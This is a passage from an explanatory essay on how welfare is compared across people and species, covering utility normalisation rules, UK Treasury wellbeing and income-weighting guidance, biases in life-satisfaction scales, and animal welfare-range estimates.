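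Arrow had already criticised 0-to-1 scaling for this in 1951, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory". Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem by measuring each person's range only over undominated options, those for which no other option or gamble is better for someone and worse for nobody. B dominates C, so C no longer affects the scale and B wins again. They also prove that, under their axioms, differences in the average score have a definite size. A's average is 0.33 below B's, and C's is 1.78 below B's. This lets them compare losses across different situations. For example, when people choose objects in a random order, the worst possible loss is high, but no other method that relies on truthful rankings alone can reduce it by more than 28 per cent.

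Undominated options can still change the result. Suppose that C gave Ann 10.1 instead of 4, while Bo and Cy still got 0. Ann would prefer C to A by a tenth of a unit, so C would no longer be dominated. C would not win, but A would now beat B by 2.22 to 2, reversing the choice.

Normalising also offers only limited protection against lying. It stops Bo from gaining by doubling all his numbers, which *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) lists among the usual reasons for normalising. But with the original C on the list, Bo can report that A is as bad for him as C, which cuts A's total from 2.24 to 1.57 and makes B win. According to the Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be immune to lying or satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives unless it makes someone a dictator.

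### The dying child and the toys

It is sometimes desirable for the ranking of two options to depend on other options. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce, in which a planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure, and will die a long and terrifying death under x. Anyone who knows this would choose y, but the children's preferences between x and y do not reveal how much is at stake for the fifth child.

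Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable options, in each of which one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The children's preferences over these options show how little a toy matters compared with a life. Suppose that, for each child, losing one toy is a ten-thousandth as bad as dying, and that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under y. If we set the scales by x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If we include the four added options, y wins by 4.9995 to 4.

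The example counts against independence, which requires the planner to ignore people's preferences over unavailable options. Peitler and Schlag use a different example, from Sen, to question menu independence, which requires that removing an option from the menu (the list of available options) never change how the others compare. Someone may prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple in a fruit basket, but prefer taking that same apple to taking nothing when there is a second one. No acceptable rule satisfies both restrictions, so Peitler and Schlag's two theorems each weaken one and keep the other. Both theorems also require expected utility for the planner, strong Pareto and anonymity, and at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

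The weakening relies on comparable options. An option is comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over the remaining options. The gamble may differ from person to person. A comparable option therefore does not extend anybody's range.

- **Menu-contingent utilitarianism.** If we keep independence and require only that removing comparable options make no difference, we must add up utilities normalised over the available options.
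- **Setting-contingent utilitarianism.** If we keep menu independence and require the planner to ignore preferences over unavailable options only when they are comparable, we must add up utilities normalised over all possible options.

The case of Ann, Bo and Cy shows why the ranges must count equally. We add three options to A, B and C, which give the three people (10, 0, 0), (4, 6, 0) and (4, 0, 7). Each is best for one person and worst for the other two. None extends anyone's range, so adding them cannot affect how A compares with B. They differ only in whom they favour, and Peitler and Schlag show that the planner must then be indifferent between them. Harsanyi's theorem implies that she uses a weighted sum, with weights a, b and c. So 10a = 4a + 6b = 4a + 7c, and therefore 6a = 6b = 7c. Each person's weight multiplied by their range is the same for all three.

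Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together, and the setting-contingent rule for government policy, where separate decisions should be consistent. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost anything. The setting-contingent rule reduces but does not remove that danger, because somebody must still decide what counts as possible. For example, A is better than B if C is a real possibility for the society in which Ann, Bo and Cy live, and otherwise B is better.

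### Equal variance

Sen objected in 1970 that setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 is not the only even-handed way to scale utilities. We could equally set the worst at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* answers that some scales are fairer than others, and argues for giving everyone's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). It deals mainly with how to weigh rival moral theories, but the method works the same way for people.

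The argument starts from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no say, so we can measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from the nearest set of equal numbers. If we treat utilities as coordinates and use straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation, so an equal say means equal variance. If we use the largest single difference instead, we get range normalisation. A second argument, from voting power, also leads to equal variance. It requires that giving anyone slightly more weight raise that person's own expected utility by the same amount, whoever that person is.

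Range normalisation doesn't depend on how the options between best and worst are spread. Suppose Fay finds every option either fine or terrible, while Gus finds one unlikely option wonderful, another dreadful, and the rest nearly equal. In everyday choices, the options are often a full unit apart on Fay's scale and hardly differ on Gus's, so she nearly always gets her way. Equalising variance instead shrinks Fay's scale relative to Gus's.

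But equal variance makes the result depend on how we count the options. With A, B and C on the list, A beats B by 0.27 standard deviations. If we list A twice, perhaps as two versions that differ only in the colour of the paperwork, B wins by 0.12. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation. To avoid arbitrary counting, we need to weight the options, and the paper proposes using the decision-maker's initial probabilities.

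The paper also recommends normalising once, across all the decisions someone might face, instead of separately for each. With separate scales, any two-option choice becomes a majority vote, which can produce Condorcet's cycle. A single scale also allows some decisions to matter more than others to the same person. Applying the method, however, requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all the options that might be on offer, and the paper acknowledges that we often will not know this.

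### People with little at stake

If one person would lose her home and two others would each lose a biscuit, range normalisation over the two options ranks saving the biscuits above saving the home. This is the main objection to scaling each person by her own preferences. Normalising over a wider set of options answers the objection in this case, because losing a home then takes up much more of anyone's range than losing a biscuit.

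A wider set does not help if people's complete ranges of welfare differ. Bo might have migraines far worse than anything Ann could feel, and far greater joys, yet the rule would count his range from 0 to 1 the same as hers. His preferences over gambles cannot reveal the difference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only strength of preference, the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare people. That argument does not address Bo's case if he cares about how much he suffers.

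How serious this is depends on what normalisation is meant to do. The paper on statistical normalisation distinguishes three claims: that people's ranges are equal, that fairness requires us to treat them as equal, and that there is no fact about how the ranges compare but we need a common scale to reach an agreement. Bo's migraines would refute the first claim but not the second. Someone might accept the second to stop a utility monster from deciding everything, though Bo could reasonably ask why fairness should mean ignoring how much he suffers. If the third is right, Bo has no fact to appeal to.

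An example from Peitler and Schlag shows how the objection applies to policy. A monopolist with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it may charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. Otherwise everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is the most people would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Sum of normalised surpluses |
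|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 |

Total surplus is higher with one price than with separate prices for students and adults. Peitler and Schlag divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the product were free, which is $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults, and weight the results by group size. Separate prices then score higher if students are at least about 29 per cent of buyers. This method counts a dollar of surplus about six times as much for a student as for an adult. That may be reasonable if students offer less because they are poor. But if they offer less because they hardly want the product, the method gives their weak interest as much influence as a strong one. Normalising cannot distinguish the two cases because students' demand looks the same in both.

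A weaker justification avoids the objection. Aziz proves that if an outcome achieves, say, 80 per cent of the highest possible normalised total, then no alternative can raise everybody's utility by more than a quarter. This remains true however we rescale anyone's utility, so it requires no comparison between people. But it doesn't determine who should win when their interests conflict.

### One transfer that raises everyone's utility

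Caradonna and Raines, who look for a common unit outside everyone's preferences, define a transfer as a rule that turns one state of affairs into another, written φₜ(x) for adding t units to state x. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding two units and then three must be the same as adding five. The transfer could be an extra kilo of rice, a percentage increase in everything a household consumes, or a shift in probability from bad prizes to good ones. People's utilities are comparable if a single transfer satisfies

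uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, from every starting point at which the transfer is possible. The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers still holds for such utilities, so a planner who satisfies its conditions must rank options by their sum. The difference is that the common unit now comes from the transfer, while the original theorem assumed it.

We can test whether utilities are comparable using each person's gradient, which lists how fast her utility rises with each good. Under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when no weighted sum of people's gradients equals zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. Equivalently, from any starting point, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. If people's interests are so opposed that no change would please all of them, there is no common unit.

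Suppose a kilo of beans raises Fay's utility by 1 and a kilo of rice raises it by 3, while for Gus the figures are 1 and ½. The gradients are (1, 3) and (1, ½), so beans are a common unit. We can make rice the common unit instead by dividing Fay's numbers by 3 and doubling Gus's. The choice of unit matters if we can give either a kilo of rice to Fay or two kilos of beans to Gus. Fay's gain is 3 and Gus's is 2 if we measure in beans, but Fay's is 1 and Gus's is 4 if we measure in rice. Peitler and Schlag use the same preferences to criticise consumer surplus, which also depends on the good we measure it in.

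In this example the test does not narrow down the exchange rate, because whatever positive number we multiply Gus's utilities by, some combination of adding and removing rice and beans will raise both people's utilities at the same rate. The test is more demanding when there are more people than goods, or when people have the same preferences. If Fay and Gus ranked everything identically, doubling his utilities would always fail the test, because any transfer that raised her utility by 1 would raise his by 2. The test therefore excludes by definition, without evidence, List's imaginary person who behaves like everyone else but feels everything a thousand times more strongly.

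### Three familiar rules as three units

Caradonna and Raines apply their definition to gambles over sums of money, assuming that everyone prefers more money to less.

- If the transfer shifts fixed amounts of probability between prizes, in a way that everyone likes, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights depend on which shift we choose.
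- If it shifts probability only from the lowest prize to the highest, everyone's range is equal and the result is relative utilitarianism.
- If it multiplies everyone's gain over the lowest prize by the same factor, the comparable utilities are the logarithms of those gains, and adding them up gives the Nash product.

When people's preferences are diverse enough, the only other possibilities are combinations of fixed shifts and proportional increases. This result excludes most ways of transforming expected utilities before adding them, and it partially answers Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's choice of utilities was arbitrary.

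The result for relative utilitarianism relies on people agreeing about which prizes are best and worst, and Ann, Bo and Cy disagree. After range normalisation over A, B and C, shifting probability from C to B helps Bo and Cy equally but does nothing for Ann, and shifting any probability to A helps Bo more than Cy. So no shift raises all three utilities at the same rate, and the range-normalised numbers fail the test.

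### A tax reform that depends on the measure

Caradonna and Raines also describe three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, which spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their money on the first of two goods. The government can increase the price of either good and would raise the same revenue either way. Economists often measure the harm with a money metric, the income a household would need at some fixed set of prices to be as well off as it is now.

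| Loss per unit of revenue | Raise price of good 1 | Raise price of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of money metrics | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Sum of comparable utilities | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Raising the price of the second good is better under money metrics, because the richest household buys most of the first good and would lose a large amount of money if its price rose. The comparable utilities use a different unit, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. Losing 1 per cent of consumption then counts the same for every household, and raising the price of the first good is better.

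Caradonna and Raines call the sum of money metrics incoherent because it fails their test. If all three households had one unit of each good, any small change that raised the first two households' money metrics by 1 would raise the third's by only 0.75, so the three metrics can't be in the same unit. This is a good reason not to treat the money total as a neutral measure, but it doesn't show that the other total is right. The other total counts equal percentage changes equally, which makes a pound worth twice as much to a household with half the income. Someone who wanted to give the poor more or less weight than that could still object.

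They acknowledge that several units may be equally valid, and the choice of unit affects even whether A or B wins. Shifting probability from C to A benefits Ann, Bo and Cy in the ratio 6 to 4 to 4. If we take that shift as the unit, each of Bo's and Cy's units counts as 1.5 of Ann's, and their combined gain from choosing B over A outweighs Ann's loss by 7.5 to 6. We could instead take as the unit a shift of probability from C to a coin toss between A and B, which benefits them in the ratio 3 to 5 to 5.5. Bo's and Cy's units then count as 0.6 and 0.55 of Ann's, and A wins because Ann's loss from B outweighs their gain by 6 to 2.8.

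## 1970s to 2026: measuring welfare and using the results in policy

A finance ministry choosing between a clinic and a railway has to use one unit of welfare, even if several are equally valid, so governments choose one by convention. The main candidates are money, years of healthy life and points on a life-satisfaction scale.

### Three official units

| Unit | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|
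| Money without weights | A pound to anyone |
| Money weighted by income | A pound to anyone with the same income |
| Quality-adjusted life year | A year of full health for anyone |
| Life-satisfaction point | One point for one year, for anyone at any level |

Cost-benefit analysis usually values a gain at what people would pay for it. Officials who add up these amounts without weighting them use the same exchange rate as Kaldor's test.

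A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in full health. Full health is 1 on this scale and death is 0, and some conditions have negative values because people consider them worse than death. Raising someone's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years produces 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health. The method resembles range normalisation, except that the same two conditions mark 0 and 1 for everyone. It therefore assumes that a healthy year is worth as much to Ann as to Bo, however differently they would enjoy it. If a permanent disability is rated at 0.6, an extra year for someone who has it counts as only 0.6 QALYs.

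In British life-satisfaction surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10. One point for one person for one year is a wellbeing year, or WELLBY. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) values a WELLBY in two ways. The first starts from the official value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), £70,158 in 2019 prices. It assumes that people without health problems would answer 8 and that people at 1 are indifferent between living and dying. A QALY then equals 7 WELLBYs, so each WELLBY is worth £10,023. The second divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, an estimate of how strongly satisfaction responds to the logarithm of income, and gives £15,615. The paper rounds these values to £10,000 and £16,000 and recommends the midpoint, £13,000. *Measuring life satisfaction*, by the housing charity HACT, reports that the Treasury's 2021 guidance uses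 the same value and range.

Other officials could have made different choices in both calculations. Some researchers put the point of indifference between life and death at about 2. Using that figure would raise the first estimate to £11,693 and halve the value of an extra year for someone whose satisfaction is 3, from 2 points to 1. The second calculation converts a result from a 1-to-7 scale to a 0-to-10 scale by multiplying it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. Multiplying by 10/6, the ratio of the scales' lengths, would give about £14,700.

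### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Researchers who average satisfaction scores treat the steps between answers as equal, as Edgeworth did with just noticeable differences. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if each step is larger than the one below it, so that people's satisfaction is proportional to the square of their answer, the second town has the higher average, 36.5 to 36.

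In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that this problem affects nearly all research using such scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur explain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, updated June 2026) that changing the spacing between answers, while keeping their order, can reverse virtually any finding. People who give the same answer may also differ in how satisfied they are, and those differences can reverse a ranking even if the steps are equal. To rank two groups by average happiness, we therefore need an assumption about how people's answers relate to their happiness. Changing the spacing alone cannot reverse the ranking if one group has a larger share of people above every step on the scale, but the two towns don't meet that condition.

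Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how unequal the steps are. In April 2026, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States answered a life-satisfaction question, then positioned a slider for each number from 0 to 10 so that the steps matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored inequality as the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. The score is 0 when the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. After corrections for low effort, the 883 people who passed the checks had an average score of 0.174, and about 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal. Squaring the answers in the example of the two towns gives a score of 0.19, so a fairly ordinary departure from equal steps is enough to produce the reversal there.

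They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60 per cent can change sign if any spacing is allowed, and about 25 per cent can if scores are limited to 0.20. Under that limit, the share is close to zero for the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Bond and Lang are therefore right that the answers alone don't establish a ranking, but a mild assumption about spacing is enough to preserve the sign of most well-supported findings.

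Policymakers often need to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. To estimate how much income would compensate someone for losing a job, an analyst divides the effect of unemployment on satisfaction by the effect of income. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that this ratio can vary substantially even when the steps between points on the satisfaction scale are only mildly unequal. We can therefore be much more confident that unemployment lowers satisfaction than that any particular sum would compensate for it.

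In a 2022 study described by Kaiser and Lepinteur, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's reported satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicts whether they later act to leave their situation. The relationship is nearly linear, which would be surprising if people chose numbers at random or if the steps between numbers on the scale differed wildly in size. But it doesn't establish a common unit, since Bo would have the same reasons to stay or go if he felt everything twice as strongly.

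Even if each step on a life satisfaction scale is an equal gain in welfare, a government may not want to value the steps equally. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people chose between distributions of satisfaction without knowing their own place in them, like Harsanyi's observer, and their choices showed an aversion to inequality. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) instead sets the importance of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100 and asks people to rate each higher step against it. Someone who rates a rise from 8 to 9 at only 50 may think that it is a smaller gain in welfare, or that an equal gain matters less when it goes to someone already doing well. Only the second view gives priority to the worse off, but both produce the same rating.

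### Whether people use the scale alike

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's 70 out of 100 may correspond to another's 80. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. They asked 3,358 people on an online task marketplace to rate, for example, the darkness of several circles and the lives of imaginary people. Two numbers described each person's use of the scale well. A shifter raises or lowers all their answers, and a stretcher spreads them out or pushes them together.

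Suppose a policy raises Ann's and Bo's satisfaction by 10 points each on a common scale. If Ann's stretcher is 1.2 and Bo's is 0.8, they will report gains of 12 and 8, and an official who adds up reported gains will count Ann's improvement one and a half times as much as Bo's. Constant shifters don't affect these gains, so only the stretchers matter to the utilitarian sum, but mistakes about the shifters can also affect leximin and prioritarian rules.

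Following the same people over time only partly solves the problem. Comparing Bo's answers with his own earlier ones removes a constant shifter but not his stretcher. Shifters and stretchers can also change. Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions after about seven weeks and estimated that roughly 55 per cent of the variation in shifters, and nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretchers, persisted. Part of an apparent change in Bo's satisfaction may therefore be a change in how he uses the scale.

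Correcting for these differences barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income, marriage and unemployment, but it changed several of the corresponding links with anxiety. This is because groups used the scale similarly near 70, the typical answer for life satisfaction, but less similarly near 55, the typical answer for freedom from anxiety. Correcting for scale use and removing random errors in people's answers together cut the estimated variance of wellbeing by more than half, and about four fifths of that reduction came from removing the errors. Uncorrected surveys can therefore greatly overstate how unequal people's wellbeing is.

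Benjamin and colleagues tested the method by comparing people's ratings of their height with their reported height in feet and inches. In standardised units, the slope between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after correction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. These are good results for detecting how people use numbers, but List's imaginary person with far stronger feelings could still rate the circles exactly as everyone else does. Questions about imaginary lives are more closely related to welfare, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives or differ in how much they sympathise. People may also interpret the same question differently. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* reports that respondents differ in which parts of life, what period and whose interests they have in mind.

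Some researchers have tried to predict satisfaction where surveys are expensive or missing. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four AI language models details about people in a survey of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, and the errors were largest for people who reported low satisfaction. After accounting for income, health and similar factors, differences between countries ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey, but mostly from −0.5 to +0.5 in the predictions. Those models are now old, but *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), using data on 93,901 people, also finds that models understate differences in wellbeing, though they largely preserve its links with social and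 economic position. A government that relied on such predictions might overlook the people who most need help.

### Equivalent income

Many economists would rather compare people by what they prefer than by how satisfied they say they are. One way to do this is to compare their equivalent incomes. A person's equivalent income is the income she would find as good as her present situation if she also had some reference condition, such as full health. Suppose Hana earns £40,000 and has chronic back pain, and would accept an income as low as £22,000 to be rid of the pain. Ivo is healthy and earns £25,000. With full health as the reference, their equivalent incomes are £22,000 and £25,000, so Hana is worse off.

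Hana might nevertheless rate her satisfaction at 8 and Ivo his at 6. She may have lowered her expectations since she became ill, or Ivo may compare himself with richer friends. Someone who thinks that welfare is a feeling of satisfaction can accept these answers and conclude that Hana is better off. A defender of equivalent income will reply that Hana would give up nearly half her income to be healthy, and that getting used to the pain has not changed this.

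Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend two principles that separate the approaches. The first is that people with the same circumstances and preferences are equally well off. The second is that if two people have the same preferences, the one whose circumstances they both prefer is better off. Satisfaction scores can violate both. If Hana and Ivo had the same preferences and both preferred his situation, the second principle would rank him as better off even if she reported higher satisfaction. Adler and Decancq argue that a planner who ranked her as better off would override the pair's shared judgement about their own lives. But they would first correct preferences that rest on false information or inconsistent reasoning, so a planner must still make some judgements on people's behalf.

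When people's preferences differ, who counts as worse off can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose Ivo would find £30,000 with Hana's back pain as good as his present life. If the reference is back pain instead of full health, Hana's equivalent income is £40,000 and Ivo's is £30,000, so Ivo now counts as worse off. The ranking changes because their indifference curves cross. Each curve joins the combinations of income and health that a person finds equally good. Adding equivalent incomes also leads to the incoherence of summed money measures.

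In *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, Decancq and Nys (2018) ask how often we can compare people's well-being without choosing a reference. They count one person as better off only if her indifference curve lies wholly above the other's, allowing for combinations that either person cannot compare. They asked 2,260 Americans to choose repeatedly between their present level of consumption and health and an imagined alternative, and used the answers to put bounds on each person's curve. They could rank about a fifth of all pairs of people, and more than half with a less demanding test that ignores some of the imagined situations.

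Equivalent income gives Hana a larger claim for feeling her pain intensely only to the extent that she would pay more to end it. This stops people from gaining a larger claim because expensive tastes leave them dissatisfied, but it also ignores intensity itself. The method avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because it uses people's preferences about situations that nobody is in, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

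### Weights in British and American guidance

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on evaluating public spending, took its current form on 5 February 2026. It tells officials how to weight money by income:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are equivalised, meaning adjusted for household size and make-up. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted results. They should consider effects they cannot price, and should not reject a project just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold.

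The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person's income rises. The weights therefore rest on Bentham's argument for helping the poor, and a prioritarian would give the poor still more weight. Applying one curve to everyone also requires comparing different people's welfare, which Robbins refused to treat as science. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and marginal utility*, similarly argues that without an objective way to make such comparisons, each of today's estimates needs strong assumptions, and governments must choose weights by judgement.

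The Treasury's own figures for this exponent differ. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which deals with comparing present and future benefits, uses 1.0 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The higher of the two WELLBY estimates also implies 1.0, because it is based on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Estimates of the exponent from satisfaction surveys also depend on whether the steps of the scale are equal.

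The WELLBY is not weighted for income or low satisfaction. The 2021 discussion paper argues that a single value is fair because a point then counts equally for rich and poor, but acknowledges that it gives no extra help to people who start with low wellbeing. The Treasury kept the WELLBY in the 2026 *Green Book*, which refers officials to supplementary guidance for its monetary value. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked in June 2026 whether that guidance would change. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that it dated from 2021 and that the new *Green Book* reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

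Circular A-4 tells US federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget revised it on 9 November 2023, giving agencies a way to weight effects by income. The conservative organisation CPAC cites an earlier complaint that this weighting was vague and would bring in environmental and social mandates by stealth. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the Office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. According to *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), the Office also replaced the 2023 version of its guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version in April 2025.

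### A railway or a bus network

Suppose a British region can build either a railway or a bus network, at the same cost to general taxation. The railway is worth £110 million to commuters with a median income of £48,000. The buses are worth £50 million to residents with a median income of £24,000. The national median is £36,000, and all the incomes are equivalised (adjusted for household size and composition).

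| Exponent | Value of railway (£ million) | Value of buses (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 110.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| 1.3 | 75.7 | 84.7 |
| 1.5 | 71.4 | 91.9 |

The ranking switches at an exponent of about 1.14. The buses rank higher under the Treasury's income weights, but the railway would rank higher under the exponent it uses for discounting. Two officials could agree on how many people will travel, how much time they will save and what they would pay, and still recommend different projects.

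Suppose the buses also reduce loneliness, raising the life satisfaction of 5,000 residents by 0.1 points for ten years. That is 5,000 WELLBYs, worth £65 million at £13,000 each, ignoring discounting and inflation since 2019. The buses are then worth £115 million even without income weights, more than the railway's £110 million. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the low end of the official range, the buses are worth only £100 million, less than the railway. But if these residents have a stretcher of 0.8, their answers understate the improvement. Correcting for this raises the gain to 6,250 WELLBYs, which makes the buses worth £112.5 million at the same £10,000, more than the railway.

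## 2020 to 2026: comparing humans with animals and artificial minds

Hens, pigs and shrimp cannot report in surveys how satisfied they are with their lives, as people can. Governments and charities must still decide how much to spend on these animals, and whether the harm farming does to them outweighs what people gain from it. Some researchers expect similar decisions about computer systems.

### Capacity for welfare and moral status

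Someone who says that a pig counts for more than a shrimp may mean that a pig has a greater capacity for welfare, so its life can go better or worse than a shrimp's. Or they may mean that a pig has higher moral status, so the same amount of suffering matters more in a pig. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* treats these as separate questions. If a shrimp's capacity were a tenth of a pig's and its moral status were half, its worst suffering would count a twentieth as much as the pig's. Fischer, who led the organisation's later estimates, assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so he only has to estimate capacity.

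The quickest way to get an exchange rate between humans and animals is to survey people. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed 50 people, and the median answers were that one human is worth 500 chickens or 35 pigs. One of his readers asked 263 people similar questions and got medians of 25 chickens and 5 pigs. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people, whose answers ranged from valuing animals almost as highly as humans to valuing them quadrillions of times less.

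The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests asking how many days of your life you would give up for an extra lifetime as another animal. He would not give up one day to live as a fly, and infers that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. But somebody might trade a year for a lifetime as a sparrow because she has always wanted to fly, which would tell us little about how sparrows feel. Rethink Priorities doubts that even zoologists' intuitions are reliable here, since people tend to favour animals with fur, big eyes and no more than four limbs.

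### From traits to welfare ranges

The alternative is to build an estimate from evidence about the animals, starting with a theory of welfare. Fischer assumes hedonism, so an animal's welfare range is the difference between the most intense pleasure and the most intense pain it can feel. For humans, he sets the top of the range at the average welfare of people in full health. Capacity for welfare is the range multiplied by lifespan.

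Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so Fischer's team considered what pleasure and pain might have evolved to do. An animal may use these feelings to judge how good or bad something is, to compare very different options, or to learn which actions to repeat. Each function suggests traits to look for, such as reversal learning, the ability to switch to a different response when the old one stops bringing a reward. The team searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species and judged how likely each species was to have each trait. When they found no evidence either way, they counted that against the species.

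They then used these judgements in several models. According to Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025), the published figures give equal weight to nine of these models. One counts 37 traits connected with pleasure and pain, so an animal that certainly had 20 of them would get 20/37, or 0.54 of the human range. Another assumes that animals with weaker cognitive abilities feel some things more intensely because they cannot reason their feelings away. A dog that sees its owner packing, for example, cannot know that the trip will be short. A third gives more weight to pleasures that require complex thought, and puts pigs between 0.23 and 0.49.

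Fischer's team then adjusted its estimates for the speed of experience and the probability of sentience. Some animals can see a light flickering at speeds at which it looks steady to humans, which might mean that they have more moments of experience per second. The team thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that flicker speeds roughly track the speed of experience, and this adjustment can push an estimate above the human value of 1. The team also multiplied each estimate by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it feels anything at all. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document from the project, gives average probabilities of 0.925 for pigs and 0.876 for chickens, so a chicken that would have a range of 0.4 if sentient gets 0.35.

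The table gives Fischer's 2023 estimates, with humans at 1, and the averages that Grilo quotes from the team's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024).

| | 5th percentile (2023) | Median (2023) | 95th percentile (2023) | Mean (book) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |

The 2023 estimates for shrimp run from no welfare to slightly more than a human's. The low figures for pigs and chickens are close to the ratios of their neuron counts to a human's, about 0.005 and 0.0026, and probably come from a model that uses neuron counts. Fischer puts more trust in rough comparisons. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he thinks it 65 per cent likely that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another. He puts the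 chance at 60 per cent that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those of the nonhuman vertebrates.

The figure for shrimp rose almost ninefold between the 2023 median and the book's mean. Part of the increase comes from comparing a median with a mean, since the technical document already gave shrimp a mean of 0.19. But Grilo reports that the book's means and medians differ little, so the median must have risen considerably too. Fischer told him in a reply that the team now stands behind only what it published in the book. A charity that still uses the 2023 median therefore gives shrimp much less weight than it would using the team's current figures.

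These figures leave out lifespan, so they don't imply that one person is worth three chickens. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80. For most decisions, though, we need to know the value of a particular change rather than of a whole life.

Fischer illustrates this with laying hens. Suppose a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, with zero in the middle of both, so humans range from −50 to 50 and hens from −5 to 5. Moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free system raises her welfare from −2.5 to −1.25. Fischer treats the distance from 0 to 50 as a year of healthy human life, so a year of this improvement is worth 1.25/50, or 0.025 of a healthy human year, and 40 hens would have to benefit for a year to equal one. The result also depends on where zero falls. If a hen's welfare ranged from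 −9 to 1, her range would still be a tenth of a human's, but the same move would raise her welfare from −4.5 to −2.25, and a year of it would be worth 0.045 of a healthy human year.

### Why Browning distinguishes comparisons within and across species

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, argues that evidence of this kind often cannot support a comparison. Suppose we give crayfish to Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she used to work with, and combine each otter's calls and heart rate into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100. Paddy may enjoy her crayfish twice as much as Sneezy enjoys his, or Sneezy may enjoy his just as much and show it less.

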